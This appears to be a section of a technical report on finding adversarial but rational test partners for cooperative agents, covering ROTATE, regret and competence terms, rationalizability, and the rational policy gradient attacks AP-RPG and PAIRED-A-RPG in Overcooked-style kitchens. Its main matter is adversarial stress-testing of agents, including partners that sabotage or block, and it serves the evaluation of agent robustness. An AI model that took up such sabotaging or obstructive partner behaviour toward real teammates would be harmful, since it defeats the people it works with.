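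Wang and colleagues tried the idea in a small game in which two players try to match each other's choice of H or T over five rounds. Either player can also choose S, which takes a point from both and ends the game. A partner that maximised regret only from the start of the game was almost certain to choose S in more than a third of the 341 situations in which play can continue, while ROTATE's partner almost never chose it.

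Adding a competence term without the mid-game measurement helped less. Even with a weight of 5, the average probability of choosing S was 0.21. In ROTATE's objective, a weight of 3 on only the situations reached with the tested agent brought this probability to zero. A weight of 5 on only the situations reached with the best response left it at 0.08. This fits the kitchen example, where all the blocking happens with the tested agent.

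To look for handshakes in the larger tasks, Wang and colleagues paired each partner with its own best response and replaced a growing share of the best response's actions with random ones. They expected the score to fall sharply if the partners relied on handshakes, but it declined smoothly. This is weak evidence against handshakes, because a handshake that depends on one early action would also fail gradually more often as the share of random actions grew.

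The size of the decline is better evidence. In Overcooked's counter circuit layout, the average return fell from 140.6 with no random actions to 140.4 with 10% random actions. If every partner had required one action out of six and blocked the kitchen otherwise, the average would have fallen to about 129. This makes widespread handshakes unlikely, though there could be a few that barely affect the average. Wang and colleagues also watched a sample of the partners in this layout and saw no blocking or hoarding.

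Some partners that a developer cares about would fail the mid-episode requirement. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef in a narrow corridor that cooks well but stops for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. Once it has stopped, no partner can finish a dish. The robot could have learned this from an objective that puts safety first, or from one that rewards it for making the tested agent fail. Wang and colleagues use the example to argue that sabotage is a property of the objective and can't be inferred from the behaviour. An agent that keeps setting off a safety stop has a fault worth finding, but the bound makes a search less likely to find it by penalising partners for stopping.

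### Results with unseen teammates

In the main ROTATE experiments, the agent trains with all the partners generated so far. Wang and colleagues then paired the trained agents with 9 to 13 unseen teammates per task, including self-play agents, hand-written programs and policies from another diversity method. They compared ROTATE with other methods, including CoMeDi and the cooperative version of PAIRED, as well as a method whose partners simply minimise the agent's return.

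| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | PAIRED | Lowest-return partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging (% of food eaten) | 89.5 | 85.8 | 63.8 | 19.0 |
| Cramped room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 85.8 | 107.9 |
| Asymmetric advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 186.2 | 258.6 |
| Counter circuit | 83.2 | 71.7 | 75.3 | 64.6 |
| Coordination ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 101.6 | 77.9 |
| Forced coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 50.5 | 36.3 |

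ROTATE came first in five of the six tasks. The exception was asymmetric advantages, the kitchen where each cook can work alone and sabotage does the least harm. In foraging and forced coordination, where an agent depends on its partner, training with the lowest-return partners produced by far the worst agents of the four.

In the cramped room layout, ROTATE's agents still earned only about a third of the estimated best return with their worst teammate. With teammates that imitated human players, they did about as well as CoMeDi's agents in most layouts and much better in the asymmetric advantages layout. The test teammates were designed to be competent, so the results don't show how the agents would cope with a beginner.

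The benefit of measuring competence mid-episode is less clear in these tasks than in the small matching game. When Wang and colleagues measured regret and competence only from the start of each episode, the resulting agents came closer to ROTATE's results in four of the six tasks than agents trained without a competence term. Moderate weights on competence gave the best results with unseen teammates in counter circuit, asymmetric advantages and forced coordination, while higher weights worked best in the other three tasks.

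Half of ROTATE already looks like a test, since the agent stays frozen during the search for a partner. Using it as one would require more accurate regret estimates. Wang and colleagues checked the best responses to five partners in counter circuit by training new best responses with twice the budget. The average return hardly changed, but the return for individual partners rose by as much as 23 points or fell by as much as 29. The highest regret in each round of training in that layout was between 25 and 50, so the error in the regret estimate for a single partner can be about as large as the regret itself.

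In asymmetric advantages, the estimated regret stayed below zero after the eighth round, although true regret cannot be negative. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to too little training of the partner and its best response. The competence guarantee has a similar weakness, because it applies only if the search finds the highest-scoring partner. In foraging, two of the 30 generated partners did nothing.

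### Regret that no agent can avoid

Even an accurate regret figure is hard to interpret without knowing the lowest regret an agent could achieve. In Wang and colleagues' task with two objects, suppose the tested agent takes the second object with probability $q$. Its regret is $1-q$ with the partner that always takes the first object and $q$ with the partner that always takes the second. These add up to 1, so the worst-case regret is always at least one half. An agent that always takes the second object has a worst-case regret of 1, which better training could reduce only to one half.

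Repeating the task changes how much of the loss is avoidable. Over ten rounds with the same partner, an agent that can see what its partner took in the first round has to guess only once and loses half a point on average. An agent that keeps guessing loses five points on average. Only the second agent has a fault to fix, even though both have the same partners.

Handshakes can make unavoidable regret very large. Suppose there are ten partners, each requiring a different opening gesture. If the agent makes the right gesture, the pair scores 240 points. If it doesn't, the partner blocks the kitchen and they score zero. An agent that has one chance to respond, and no clue which partner it is facing, must have at most a one in ten chance of making the right gesture with at least one of them. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least 216 points, even if it cooks perfectly.

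The avoidable part of an agent's worst-case regret is the amount by which it exceeds the lowest worst-case regret that any single agent could achieve:

$$\max_\mu CR(\pi,\mu)-\min_{\pi'}\max_\mu CR(\pi',\mu)$$

The second term is hard to calculate outside small games, but a developer can bound it by training another agent on the partners that the search found. If the tested agent's worst regret with those partners is 100 and the other agent's is 30, at least 70 points were avoidable. The other agent must not be told which partner it has, because a separate best response for each partner would bring every regret to zero without showing that any one agent could do the same.

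## Requiring the partner to be rational

A competence bound works only if the developer picks a sensible threshold. Lauffer and colleagues propose a condition that needs no threshold. A test partner may follow a policy only if it would be the best choice with at least one possible teammate, which rules out policies that give up reward with every possible teammate.

### The rationality constraint

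Definition 3.2 in their paper attaches this condition to any objective that rewards a partner for another agent's failure. If the objective is the tested agent's lowest return, the search becomes

$$\min_{\mu}V(\pi,\mu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu\in\mathrm{BR}(\pi')\ \text{for some policy }\pi'$$

Here $\pi$ is the tested agent's policy, and $\pi'$ is any policy that someone in the tested agent's seat could follow. The test depends on allowing the two to differ. In a common-payoff game, a partner that had to be a best response to $\pi$ itself would help the tested agent score as much as it could. Under Definition 3.2, the partner can suit a different teammate from the one it has. For example, if two cooks each leave the plates to the other, they serve no soup, even though each cook's behavior would be sensible with a teammate who handled the plates.

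The partner's own reward determines what counts as a best response, so the definition also covers games where the players have different rewards. In a zero-sum game, the rationality constraint has no effect because the most damaging opponent is already a best response to the tested agent.

Requiring the partner to be rational fixes the problem in the small game, where an unrestricted partner always picked column E. Column C scores 1 with the tested agent's row A and 0 with its other row, column D does the reverse, and E scores −1 with both. If the partner's teammate picks row A with probability $p$, C is best when $p$ is above one half, D is best when $p$ is below one half, and any mixture of C and D is equally good when $p$ is exactly one half. E is never best, so a rational partner never picks it.

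The tested agent can now affect its score. If it picks A with probability $p$, the most damaging rational partner holds it to

$$\min(p,\,1-p)$$

An agent that always picks A earns 0, because the search selects D. The score rises as the agent moves probability from A to B, and it peaks at 0.5 when the agent picks each with equal probability. Lauffer and colleagues identify this even mixture as the only equilibrium of the constrained problem. The mixture guarantees the agent 0.5, but it also earns only 0.5 with a partner that plays C, while always picking A would earn 1.

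### A dominated action that regret selects

An action strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Lauffer and colleagues use the following common-payoff game to show that methods based on low cross-play can select a strictly dominated action. The tested agent chooses the row.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

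C yields 0.1 more reward than D if the teammate plays A and 1 more if the teammate plays B. No teammate makes D the best choice, so the rationality constraint excludes it.

Suppose the tested agent always plays B. With a partner that plays C, it earns 0 where a best response would earn 1, so its regret is 1. With a partner that plays D, it earns −1 where a best response would earn 0.9, so its regret is 1.9. A search for the highest regret therefore selects the partner that plays D. But both partners expose the same flaw, that the agent plays B when the best response is A, and playing D only makes that flaw look almost twice as severe.

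Competence is a poor filter in this game because a partner that plays D can earn 0.9 out of a possible 1, which passes any cut-off up to 0.9. If the score is regret plus $\lambda$ times competence, C gets $1+\lambda$ and D gets $1.9+0.9\lambda$, so D scores higher until $\lambda$ reaches 9. Hiding the partner's identity doesn't help either, because each player moves once and sees nothing beforehand. Lauffer and colleagues base their objection to that approach on games of this kind.

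The constraint can also exclude partners that a developer might want to test with. In another of their games, column E scores 1 with either row. Column C scores 0.9 with row A and 0 with row B, and column D scores 0 with row A and 0.9 with row B. Only E is rational, so every tested agent passes with a score of 1. But a partner that plays C loses only 0.1 if its teammate plays A, and a person could easily make a mistake of that size.

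Relaxing the constraint to admit any partner within 0.1 of a best response would bring back column C in this game. It would also bring back column D in the game above, which is just as close to a best response when the teammate plays A. We therefore can't distinguish a small mistake from sabotage by how much payoff the partner gives up with the teammate that suits it best.

### Best responses and beliefs

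Game theorists studied this condition decades before anyone used it to train test partners. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently asked what rationality alone implies about how people play a game. In this literature, a belief is a set of probabilities that a player assigns to the other players' choices. Bernheim calls a strategy irrational if it is not a best response to any belief. A trained policy need not hold beliefs. Definition 3.2 only requires that the policy be optimal with some teammate, and a teammate that randomises its choices with the same probabilities can replace the belief.

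In a finite two-player game, an action is a best response to some belief exactly when no other action or mixture of actions strictly dominates it. One direction is immediate, because if C strictly dominates D, then D has a lower expected payoff than C under every belief.

For the other half, suppose nothing strictly dominates an action $b$. Consider a game in which one player chooses a replacement for $b$ to maximize the gain over $b$, while an opponent chooses the teammate's action to minimize it. No replacement gains against every teammate action, so the first player cannot guarantee a gain. By the minimax theorem for finite zero-sum games, the opponent then has a mixture of teammate actions against which no replacement gains anything. If the partner believes the teammate plays that mixture, $b$ is a best response.

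Mixtures matter for the partner's choices too. Suppose the first game also has a cautious column F, which gives the partner 0.4 with either row. Neither C nor D dominates F, because C gives the partner nothing with row B and D gives it nothing with row A. But choosing between C and D by coin toss gives the partner an average of 0.5 with either row, so F is never a best response. The rationality constraint therefore excludes a partner that always makes this cautious choice.

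The match between beliefs and dominance may not hold outside these small games. With three or more players, Bernheim assumes that a player treats the others' choices as independent. This rules out some beliefs and so excludes more strategies than dominance would. In games with many steps, a teammate may need memory to pick one of two plans at the start and stick to it. Lauffer and colleagues define policies without memory, but note that their methods extend to policies with memory.

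### Further rounds of reasoning

Definition 3.2 requires the partner to be rational but places no limits on the teammate that the partner suits, who could play very badly. Bernheim and Pearce go further by assuming that each player is rational, knows that the others are rational, knows that they know it, and so on. A strategy that survives all of this reasoning is called rationalizable.

In a finite two-player game, one can find these strategies by repeated deletion. The first round removes every strategy that is not a best response to any belief about the other player's strategy. Each later round removes strategies that are best responses only to beliefs that include deleted strategies, until a round removes nothing. The rationality constraint corresponds to the first round alone.

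A made-up kitchen example shows what the next round would do. The partner has a clean plate and can hand it to a robot or leave it on a counter. The numbers are the number of soups served.

| | Hand over the plate | Leave it on the counter |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot watches both places** | 3 | 2 |
| **Robot waits for a handover** | 3 | 0 |
| **Robot drops whatever it receives** | 0 | 1 |

Leaving the plate on the counter makes sense only if the robot is at least 50% likely to drop it. Definition 3.2 allows a partner that does this, because it is a best response to a robot that drops plates. If the tested robot waits for a handover, it serves nothing with this partner, while a robot that watched both the counter and the handover spot would have served two soups.

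The first round removes the robot that drops plates, because it does worse than one that watches both places, whatever its partner does. With that robot gone, handing over the plate is always better than what the adversarial partner does, so the second round removes that partner too. The tested robot then serves three soups and appears to have no fault.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what people expect of robots. A person who has seen an earlier model drop plates has a good reason to use the counter, and a robot that never looks there will fail that person. The second round assumes that the partner trusts the tested agent to act sensibly, but a developer runs the test because nobody yet knows whether the agent will. Bernheim also doubts that people check their beliefs beyond a limited number of levels.

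Further rounds don't remove arbitrary conventions. In the game with the even mixture, row A and column C are best responses to each other, as are B and D. All four choices therefore survive every round.

### Three meanings of "plausible"

A developer may want a test partner with a plausible strategy. "Plausible" could mean that the strategy is rational for some belief, that it is rational for a reasonable belief, or that it is common among the partners the agent will actually meet. Definition 3.2 covers only the first meaning.

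Bernheim separates rationality from plausibility with the economist Thomas Schelling's example of two people who must meet in New York without having arranged a place. Going to any place is rational for someone who expects the other person to go there. People with similar backgrounds tend to succeed because locals go to Grand Central Station and tourists to the Empire State Building. If a local has to meet a tourist and each knows the other's habit, no place stands out. Bernheim treats where they will go as a question of psychology, since it can't be predicted from their rationality alone.

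Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested language models on a game in which the three meanings of "rational" imply different behavior. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to name the animal. Alice can end the game and earn one point, signal to Bob by turning a light on or off without losing points, or give up five points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. The team earns 10 points if Bob guesses correctly, loses 10 if he guesses wrong, and earns half a point if he declines to guess.

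Alice is rational to turn the light on for a cat and off for a dog if she believes Bob reads the light that way, since she earns 10 points with such a Bob. The opposite code is just as rational if she believes Bob uses that one. If Alice and Bob use different codes, they lose 10 points.

Her belief about Bob is harder to defend. If Bob shares her code with probability $q$ and uses the opposite one otherwise, signalling earns $10q-10(1-q)=20q-10$ on average. Removing the wall earns a certain 5 if Bob then names the animal he sees, so signalling is better only if $q$ is above 0.75. Two strangers who have not agreed on a code have no reason to put $q$ above one half, so Hayler and colleagues treat removing the wall as the right choice.

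Many of the models did something else, even though their instructions were to aim for high scores with independent partners. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean a cat. In one recorded game, GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light to mean a dog and called this the natural convention. When the researchers gave each model the same situation 100 times, two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, chose to remove the wall.

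Some actual partners were not rational under any belief about Bob. Models from the Grok, Ministral and Qwen3-Max families turned on the light regardless of which animal they saw, so the light gave Bob no information. Whatever Bob does when the light is on, the expected scores for a cat and for a dog add up to at most one point. For at least one of the animals, Alice would do better by ending the game and taking the certain point. Her policy is therefore not a best response to any Bob, and Definition 3.2 excludes it.

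Small details can change how common each policy is. The GPT models removed the wall more often after Hayler and colleagues renamed the signals "red light" and "blue light". GPT-5.2 removed it in about 75% of cases at first, but in only about 5% when the prompt described the other player as an identical copy. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. A set of likely partners based on one group of models, or one wording of the task, may therefore go out of date quickly, whereas a check for rationality needs only the rules and rewards of the game.

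### Are arbitrary conventions a fair test?

A rational partner can follow a convention that the tested agent had no way to know. Other-Play, which trains an agent with relabelled copies of itself, addresses this directly. It starts from the symmetries of a game, which are relabellings that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two levers that both pay 1 is a symmetry, and so is swapping left and right when drivers have yet to agree on a side of the road. If $\phi$ is a relabelling drawn at random from the set of symmetries $\Phi$, the training objective is

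$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[V(\pi,\phi(\pi))\big]$$

Hu and colleagues prove that this score equals the return of two players who each shuffle their own labels independently. They also show that if one designer uses Other-Play, another designer with no shared labels cannot do better than to use it too.

In the game where one of the ten levers gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1, an Other-Play agent pulls that lever. A search under the rationality constraint can find a partner that always pulls lever seven. This partner satisfies the constraint because it is a best response to a teammate who also pulls lever seven, but the Other-Play agent scores zero with it.

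The constrained search would give a better score to an agent that picks almost at random. Every lever is a best response to a partner who pulls it, so an agent's worst-case score is the probability that it pulls a lever times that lever's payoff, for the lever where this product is lowest. The highest possible worst-case score is about 0.099, which an agent gets by making the product equal for all ten levers. That agent would earn about a tenth of a point with any partner that always pulls the same lever, including the Other-Play agent.

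Regret is a fairer measure. The Other-Play agent has a regret of 1 with the partner that pulls lever seven, but no agent can get its worst-case regret below about 0.89 in this game. Only about 0.11 of the loss is therefore avoidable, and an agent that avoided it would have to give up most of the 0.9 that the Other-Play agent earns with other strangers who reason well.

A convention is a fairer test when the agent has time to notice it, which it doesn't in the lever game, where the players see nothing before they choose. Lauffer and colleagues describe a partner in the cramped room kitchen that exposed the self-play agent by moving counterclockwise, when the agent's behaviour worked only if both cooks went clockwise. Neither direction is better, but the cooks can see each other, so an agent that keeps walking into its partner's path for a whole episode has a fault that better training could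 remove.

To tell the cases apart, a developer can train one new agent with every relabelled version of the test partner, without telling it which version it is paired with. If this agent does well with all of them, the tested agent could have too. If it also fails, either the convention has to be guessed or the training was inadequate.

Hu and colleagues assume that the agent's partners are themselves designed to work with strangers, and a partner that insists on lever seven doesn't meet that assumption. Such partners were common among the language models that played the cat and dog game. Even designers who all use Other-Play may need some further agreement. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) examines a two-stage lever game in which Other-Play can produce several policies that don't work together. It proves that an Other-Play algorithm does worse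 than it could unless it settles on a single class of equivalent policies, and it adds a tie-breaking rule.

### Two gaps in longer games

The payoff tables above describe games in which each player makes one choice. In games with many steps, Definition 3.2 allows two kinds of partner that a developer would want to exclude. Lauffer and colleagues don't raise these cases, which come from this report's analysis of the definition.

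The first gap is that an idle teammate can make every partner policy rational. In the forced coordination kitchen, neither cook can serve a soup alone. If the teammate does nothing, every partner policy earns zero, so every policy is a best response and the constraint excludes none of them. Even a partner that refuses to pass onions counts as rational, because refusing is a best response to a teammate who wouldn't have cooked them.

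The same is true in the coin-matching game STORM. The unrestricted partner that collected no coins loses nothing when its teammate also collects none. The partners that Lauffer and colleagues trained under their constraint allowed matches, so their training method evidently doesn't produce every kind of partner that the definition allows.

A short derivation shows which games have this gap. If $\mu$ is a best response to $\pi'$ in a common-payoff game, then the best return anyone can earn with $\mu$ satisfies

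$$V(\mathrm{BR}(\mu),\mu)\ \ge\ V(\pi',\mu)=\max_{\mu'}V(\pi',\mu')\ \ge\ \min_{\pi''}\max_{\mu'}V(\pi'',\mu')$$

The quantity on the right is what an ideal partner could earn with the worst possible teammate. A rational partner must earn at least this much with some teammate. The minimum is 0.5 in the game with the even mixture, so every rational partner there is useful to at least one teammate, but it is zero in forced coordination.

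The worst-case score can be zero even where one cook could manage alone. In the cramped room, for example, if a teammate stands in front of the plate dispenser before anyone has taken a plate, its partner scores zero whatever policy it follows.

Definition 3.2 also fails to rule out handshakes. The partner that blocks the kitchen unless someone moves its plate is a best response to a teammate who always moves it, because the blocking never happens with that teammate and so never lowers the partner's score. Measuring competence only from the start of an episode has the same weakness. A partner without memory can still carry out this handshake, because it only has to see whether the plate is still there.

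### Beliefs that leave nothing out

Refusing to help in the forced coordination kitchen is weakly dominated, meaning it never does better than helping and sometimes does worse. Asheim and Dufwenberg point out that a rationalizable strategy can still be weakly dominated.

Bernheim gives a game in which two players each name a positive whole number and the lower number wins. Naming 1 is the only sensible choice. But naming 50 does just as well if the other player is certain to name 60, so 50 survives every round of deletion.

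A natural remedy is to forbid such certainty. A belief has full support if it gives every possible choice some probability, however small. Applied to test partners, the condition becomes

$$\mu\in\mathrm{BR}(\pi')\quad\text{with}\quad\pi'(a\mid s)>0\ \text{for every action }a\text{ in every situation }s$$

Bernheim uses a version of this idea to refine rationalizability, treating the small probabilities as the chances that any player might make a mistake. Pearce proposes a stronger form of rationalizability for players who are "cautious" as well as rational.

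With full support, the handshake partner is no longer a best response. Suppose the teammate fails to move the plate in 10% of episodes, and a partner that kept cooperating would still earn 140 points in each of them. Blocking the kitchen in those episodes then loses an average of 14 points per episode overall.

Full support also closes the gap with idle teammates, but sometimes only in theory. The teammate now occasionally does something useful, so a partner that helps at those moments earns more than one that never helps, though the difference may be tiny. If serving a soup takes 20 particular actions in a row and the teammate picks among six actions at random, it succeeds less than once in a quadrillion attempts, which is too rare for the benefit of being ready to help to show up in any training run.

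A more practical version would make the teammate follow a competent policy in, say, one episode out of ten, instead of adding random actions. Bernheim reports a similar idea in Pearce's work, that of limiting mistakes to choices a player could rationally justify.

Even a rational partner can use a handshake to recognise an outsider and then change its behaviour. If the tested agent misses the signal, the partner may switch to whichever convention damages the agent most, provided that convention suits some teammate who would also have missed the signal. It can no longer respond by simply obstructing the agent.

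### Rationality in every situation

One can also require the partner to be rational in every situation the game could reach, including those its expected teammate would never reach. Bernheim calls a similar condition subgame rationalizability. It requires a strategy to be a best response in every subgame, which is the part of a game that remains after a point where every player knows what has happened so far. In a kitchen where both cooks see everything, blocking would have to be a best response for the handshake partner even after the other cook has ignored the plate.

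In a task that needs both agents, the handshake partner could still meet this requirement, because its behavior may be rational with a teammate who ignores the plate and then does nothing for the rest of the episode. Blocking that teammate doesn't reduce the reward, since the task would fail anyway. Requiring rationality in every situation therefore removes the handshake partner only if another condition, such as full support, rules out the idle teammate.

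Another way to rule it out is to require the partner to draw sensible conclusions from what it sees. Bernheim argues that players can learn about one another's beliefs from earlier moves, because only some justifiable strategies could have led to the present situation. A cook who ignores the plate but fetches onions is plainly trying to make soup. The partner would have to act on that conclusion and could not treat the cook as idle.

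These requirements can become so strict that no useful test partner is left. Bernheim considers games in which players take turns, see every move and are never indifferent between two outcomes. If players are rational in every subgame and all of them know this, each has only one strategy left, found by working backwards from the end of the game. In a common-payoff game, that strategy follows the best possible team plan. The tested agent would therefore face only an ideal teammate, so the test could not show how it copes with anyone else.

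Most kitchens have ties between equally good options. Two routes around a counter may be equally short, or both cooks may be equally well placed to fetch the plates. Partners with different conventions can then meet even the strict requirements, and the tested agent still has to work out which partner it has.

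## Computing rational test partners

A partner satisfies the rationality constraint if its policy is the best choice when playing with some possible teammate. In a payoff table, a researcher can look for that teammate by trying every row. A kitchen task has far too many possible teammates for this, and Lauffer and colleagues describe the constraint as difficult to build into a single training objective. Their algorithm, rational policy gradient (RPG), trains the teammate as a separate policy called the manipulator. The test partner learns to cooperate with the manipulator, while the manipulator learns behaviour that makes the test partner badly suited to the tested agent.

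### Separating the two aims

An unrestricted test partner sabotages the game because it earns more when the team does worse. In RPG, the test partner earns only the game's own reward, and the adversarial aim belongs to the manipulator. If $\pi^M$ is the manipulator's policy and $O$ is the adversarial objective, the two policies solve

$$\text{test partner: }\max_{\mu}V(\pi^M,\mu)\qquad\qquad\text{manipulator: }\max_{\pi^M}O(\pi,\mu)$$

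In the simplest attack, $O(\pi,\mu)=-V(\pi,\mu)$.

The manipulator takes the tested agent's seat in a separate copy of the game, so it never plays with the tested agent. It can raise $O$ only by changing what the test partner learns. Suppose a cook's only colleague circles the kitchen counterclockwise. The cook will learn to circle that way too, because that serves the most soup, and may then work terribly with someone who goes clockwise. When training ends, the researcher discards the manipulator and keeps the test partner.

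### Steering another policy's learning

Let $\theta$ stand for the test partner's parameters (the numbers that define its neural network) and $\phi$ for the manipulator's. The test partner improves by an ordinary policy gradient step:

$$\theta'=\theta+\eta_1\nabla_\theta V(\phi,\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta V$ is the direction in which a small change to $\theta$ raises the return fastest, and $\eta_1$ is the size of the step. The manipulator then takes a step of its own, using the test partner's parameters after the update:

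$$\phi\leftarrow\phi+\eta_2\nabla_\phi O(\pi,\theta')$$

An ordinary gradient would be no use to the manipulator. It isn't in the game that $O$ measures, so if the test partner stays fixed, changing $\phi$ makes no difference and the gradient is zero. All of the manipulator's influence runs through $\theta'$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\phi O(\pi,\theta')=\eta_1\big[\nabla_\phi\nabla_\theta V(\phi,\theta)\big]\nabla_{\theta'}O(\pi,\theta')$$

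The last factor gives the changes to the test partner that would most harm the tested agent. The factor in brackets is a second derivative that measures how a change in the manipulator's behaviour would alter the direction in which the test partner learns. RPG therefore needs higher-order gradients.

The technique comes from opponent shaping, in which an agent treats the other players as learners and tries to influence what they learn (*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, 2026). *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) splits the shaping agent's gradient into two terms. The direct term measures how the agent's play affects its own return, and the shaping term, which is the only one a manipulator has, measures how its play affects the other player's learning.

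The small game with columns C, D and E shows the mechanism at work. Suppose the tested agent always plays A. The manipulator plays A with probability $m$, and the test partner plays C with probability $c$ and D otherwise. Their return together is $mc+(1-m)(1-c)$, whose slope in $c$ is $2m-1$, so one learning step gives

$$c'=c+\eta_1(2m-1)$$

The tested agent earns $c'$ with the updated partner. Raising $m$ raises $c'$ at a rate of $2\eta_1$, so the manipulator lowers $m$ by playing B more often. Once $m$ is below one half, the test partner starts to move towards D, and eventually it always plays D. The test partner then earns 1 with the manipulator and 0 with the tested agent. Column E would hurt the tested agent more, but the test partner loses a point by playing it whichever row the manipulator plays, so the manipulator cannot make E worth learning.

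In a kitchen, nobody can write down the return as a formula, so the researcher has to estimate the gradients from recorded play. The usual estimator gives a correct first derivative but omits the effect of the manipulator's actions on the test partner's update. Lauffer and colleagues use Loaded DiCE, an estimator that preserves that dependence. As with the unrestricted search, an outside tester needs no access to the frozen agent's parameters.

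### The update loop

One round of training, which the paper sets out as Algorithm 1, goes as follows when the target is a frozen agent:

1. Copy the test partner.
2. Let the copy play with the manipulator and take a learning step, and repeat this $N$ times.
3. Pair the updated copy with the tested agent and record the games.
4. Update the manipulator to improve the adversarial objective, differentiating back through all $N$ of the copy's learning steps.
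5. Discard the copy, and let the real test partner take one ordinary learning step with the updated manipulator.

The copy serves as a forecast. With $N=1$, the manipulator adjusts to the immediate effect of its behaviour, and with a larger $N$ it can account for where the learning is heading. A larger step size for the copy has a similar effect without the extra computation. In STORM, the copy learned four times as fast as the real test partner, and the manipulator's learning rate was 80 times the test partner's. Lauffer and colleagues found that the manipulator often needed a much higher learning rate to have enough influence.

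They checked the loop on payoff tables small enough to solve by hand. In the game with columns C, D and E, they let the tested agent learn as well. With enough lookahead, it settled on the even mixture of A and B, which is the correct answer. In rock-paper-scissors, the players cycled between the three moves when the lookahead was about eight steps or shorter. With longer lookahead, they settled on choosing at random, which is also correct.

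### Partner-play regularisation

The test partner practises with one policy and then plays with another, which a manipulator can exploit. Suppose the manipulator never puts a plate on a counter during practice. The test partner may then freeze when the tested agent leaves one there. The team's score collapses, as the manipulator's objective requires, but the fault lies with the test partner, because freezing is just how its network happens to behave in a situation it wasn't trained on.

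Lauffer and colleagues therefore mix some games with the tested agent into the test partner's training. They call this partner-play regularisation. With a weight of $\varepsilon$ on these games, the test partner maximises

$$(1-\varepsilon)V(\pi^M,\mu)+\varepsilon V(\pi,\mu)$$

If $\varepsilon$ is too small, the manipulator can still win by keeping the test partner away from the situations that matter. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the test partner learns to cooperate with the tested agent. In the small game, suppose the tested agent always plays A and the manipulator always plays B. The test partner earns $\varepsilon$ from C and $1-\varepsilon$ from D, so when $\varepsilon$ is above one half it picks C, whatever the manipulator does. The tested agent then scores 1 and appears to have no flaw.

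The experiments used a weight of 0.1 in Overcooked and Hanabi, 0.15 in STORM, and zero in the payoff tables. For training populations of agents, weights of 0.05 to 0.1 gave more diverse strategies and weights of 0.1 to 0.2 gave more robust agents.

Partner-play may also discourage the handshakes that Definition 3.2 allows. A partner that blocks the kitchen unless someone moves its plate loses reward in its practice games with the tested agent, much as it would if its expected teammate sometimes missed the signal but cooked competently. But if the tested agent can't do the task at all, blocking it doesn't reduce the partner's reward.

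The same term can also hide flaws. If a test partner can tell the tested agent from the manipulator, it can follow one convention with the manipulator and adapt to the tested agent's habits, earning the most with both. The manipulator can then do little damage. Partner-play is therefore safest where the test partner cannot easily recognise who it is playing with.

### Two attacks on a fixed agent

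RPG can carry different adversarial objectives, and two of its versions attack a frozen agent. AP-RPG (AP for adversarial policy) looks for the rational partner with the lowest return:

$$\min_{\pi^M}V(\pi,\mu)\quad\text{with}\quad\mu\in\mathrm{BR}(\pi^M)$$

PAIRED-A-RPG (A for attack) looks for the highest regret. As in PAIRED, an antagonist, $\pi^A$, stands in for the best response:

$$\max_{\pi^M}\big[V(\pi^A,\mu)-V(\pi,\mu)\big]\quad\text{with}\quad\mu\in\mathrm{BR}(\pi^M)$$

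The manipulator and the antagonist both play in the tested agent's place. The manipulator gives the test partner its habits, and the antagonist measures how well an agent could do with a partner that has those habits.

The choice between AP-RPG and PAIRED-A-RPG matters when Definition 3.2 fails to exclude obstruction. A partner that blocks the plate dispenser in the cramped room can satisfy the definition. The tested agent earns zero with it, so AP-RPG ranks no partner higher. A best response also earns zero, so the blocker's regret is zero and PAIRED-A-RPG does not favor it. If the tested agent earns 5 with another partner and a best response earns 240, AP-RPG ranks that partner just below the blocker, while PAIRED-A-RPG gives it a regret of 235. In the version of STORM where players cannot see each other, Lauffer and colleagues found that PAIRED-A-RPG exposed weaknesses more consistently.

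PAIRED-A-RPG requires training a third network, the antagonist, whose mistakes affect the result. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for training and testing agents with unfamiliar teammates, includes a benchmark study which found that reinforcement learning from scratch underestimates best-response returns. The antagonist's task is harder still because the test partner changes while it learns. The search may therefore miss a partner that the antagonist hasn't yet learned to work with. For most of its teammates, the library estimates the best return by trying every trained best response with each teammate and keeping the highest score. A tester could do the same after the attack, using antagonists from several runs.

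### The partner that walks the other way

AP-RPG produced the counterclockwise partner that cut a self-play agent's return in the cramped room from 240 to 4.6, or from twelve soups per episode to about one every four episodes. Lauffer and colleagues give the lower score as zero on their project page. The two cooks met head-on, and each acted as if the other would move aside.

A developer learns something more specific from this partner than from one that blocks the plate dispenser. The agent relies on an unstated rule about who goes which way, and the fix is to train it with partners who break that rule. A developer might also plausibly meet such a partner. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) shows that self-play agents in Overcooked move around the kitchen in quite different patterns depending on their random seed. Lauffer and colleagues found, though, that self-play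 agents often converge on a single strategy in the cramped room, which would explain why cross-play between seeds can look perfect there.

The 4.6 figure is a return, so judging how much of the loss was avoidable also requires the score of a best response with the same partner. The behaviour suggests that score would be high, since an agent that stepped aside could get past. But the test partner doesn't step aside either, because it has learned one direction and the rationality constraint doesn't require it to give way when that isn't working. A person walking counterclockwise would probably try something else after a few seconds. The attack therefore shows that the agent cannot handle a stubborn partner, but it is weaker evidence of how the agent would do with a flexible one.

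A developer may not need an adversarial search to find flaws of this kind. *PopGen* (2026) paired several cooking agents with four partners that each do only part of the job. Two load the pot but never serve, and two plate and serve but never fetch an onion. With three of the four partners, the self-play agent's team could not have served any soup. When paired with a partner that filled the pot without starting it, the agent fetched a dish about 22 times per episode and never started the pot. The agent trained by the paper's own method loaded the pot when paired with the two partners that serve, so that part of the failure was avoidable. Partners like these are a sensible baseline for adversarial attacks, since an attack that does no better adds little.

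### Telling incompatible strategies from sabotage

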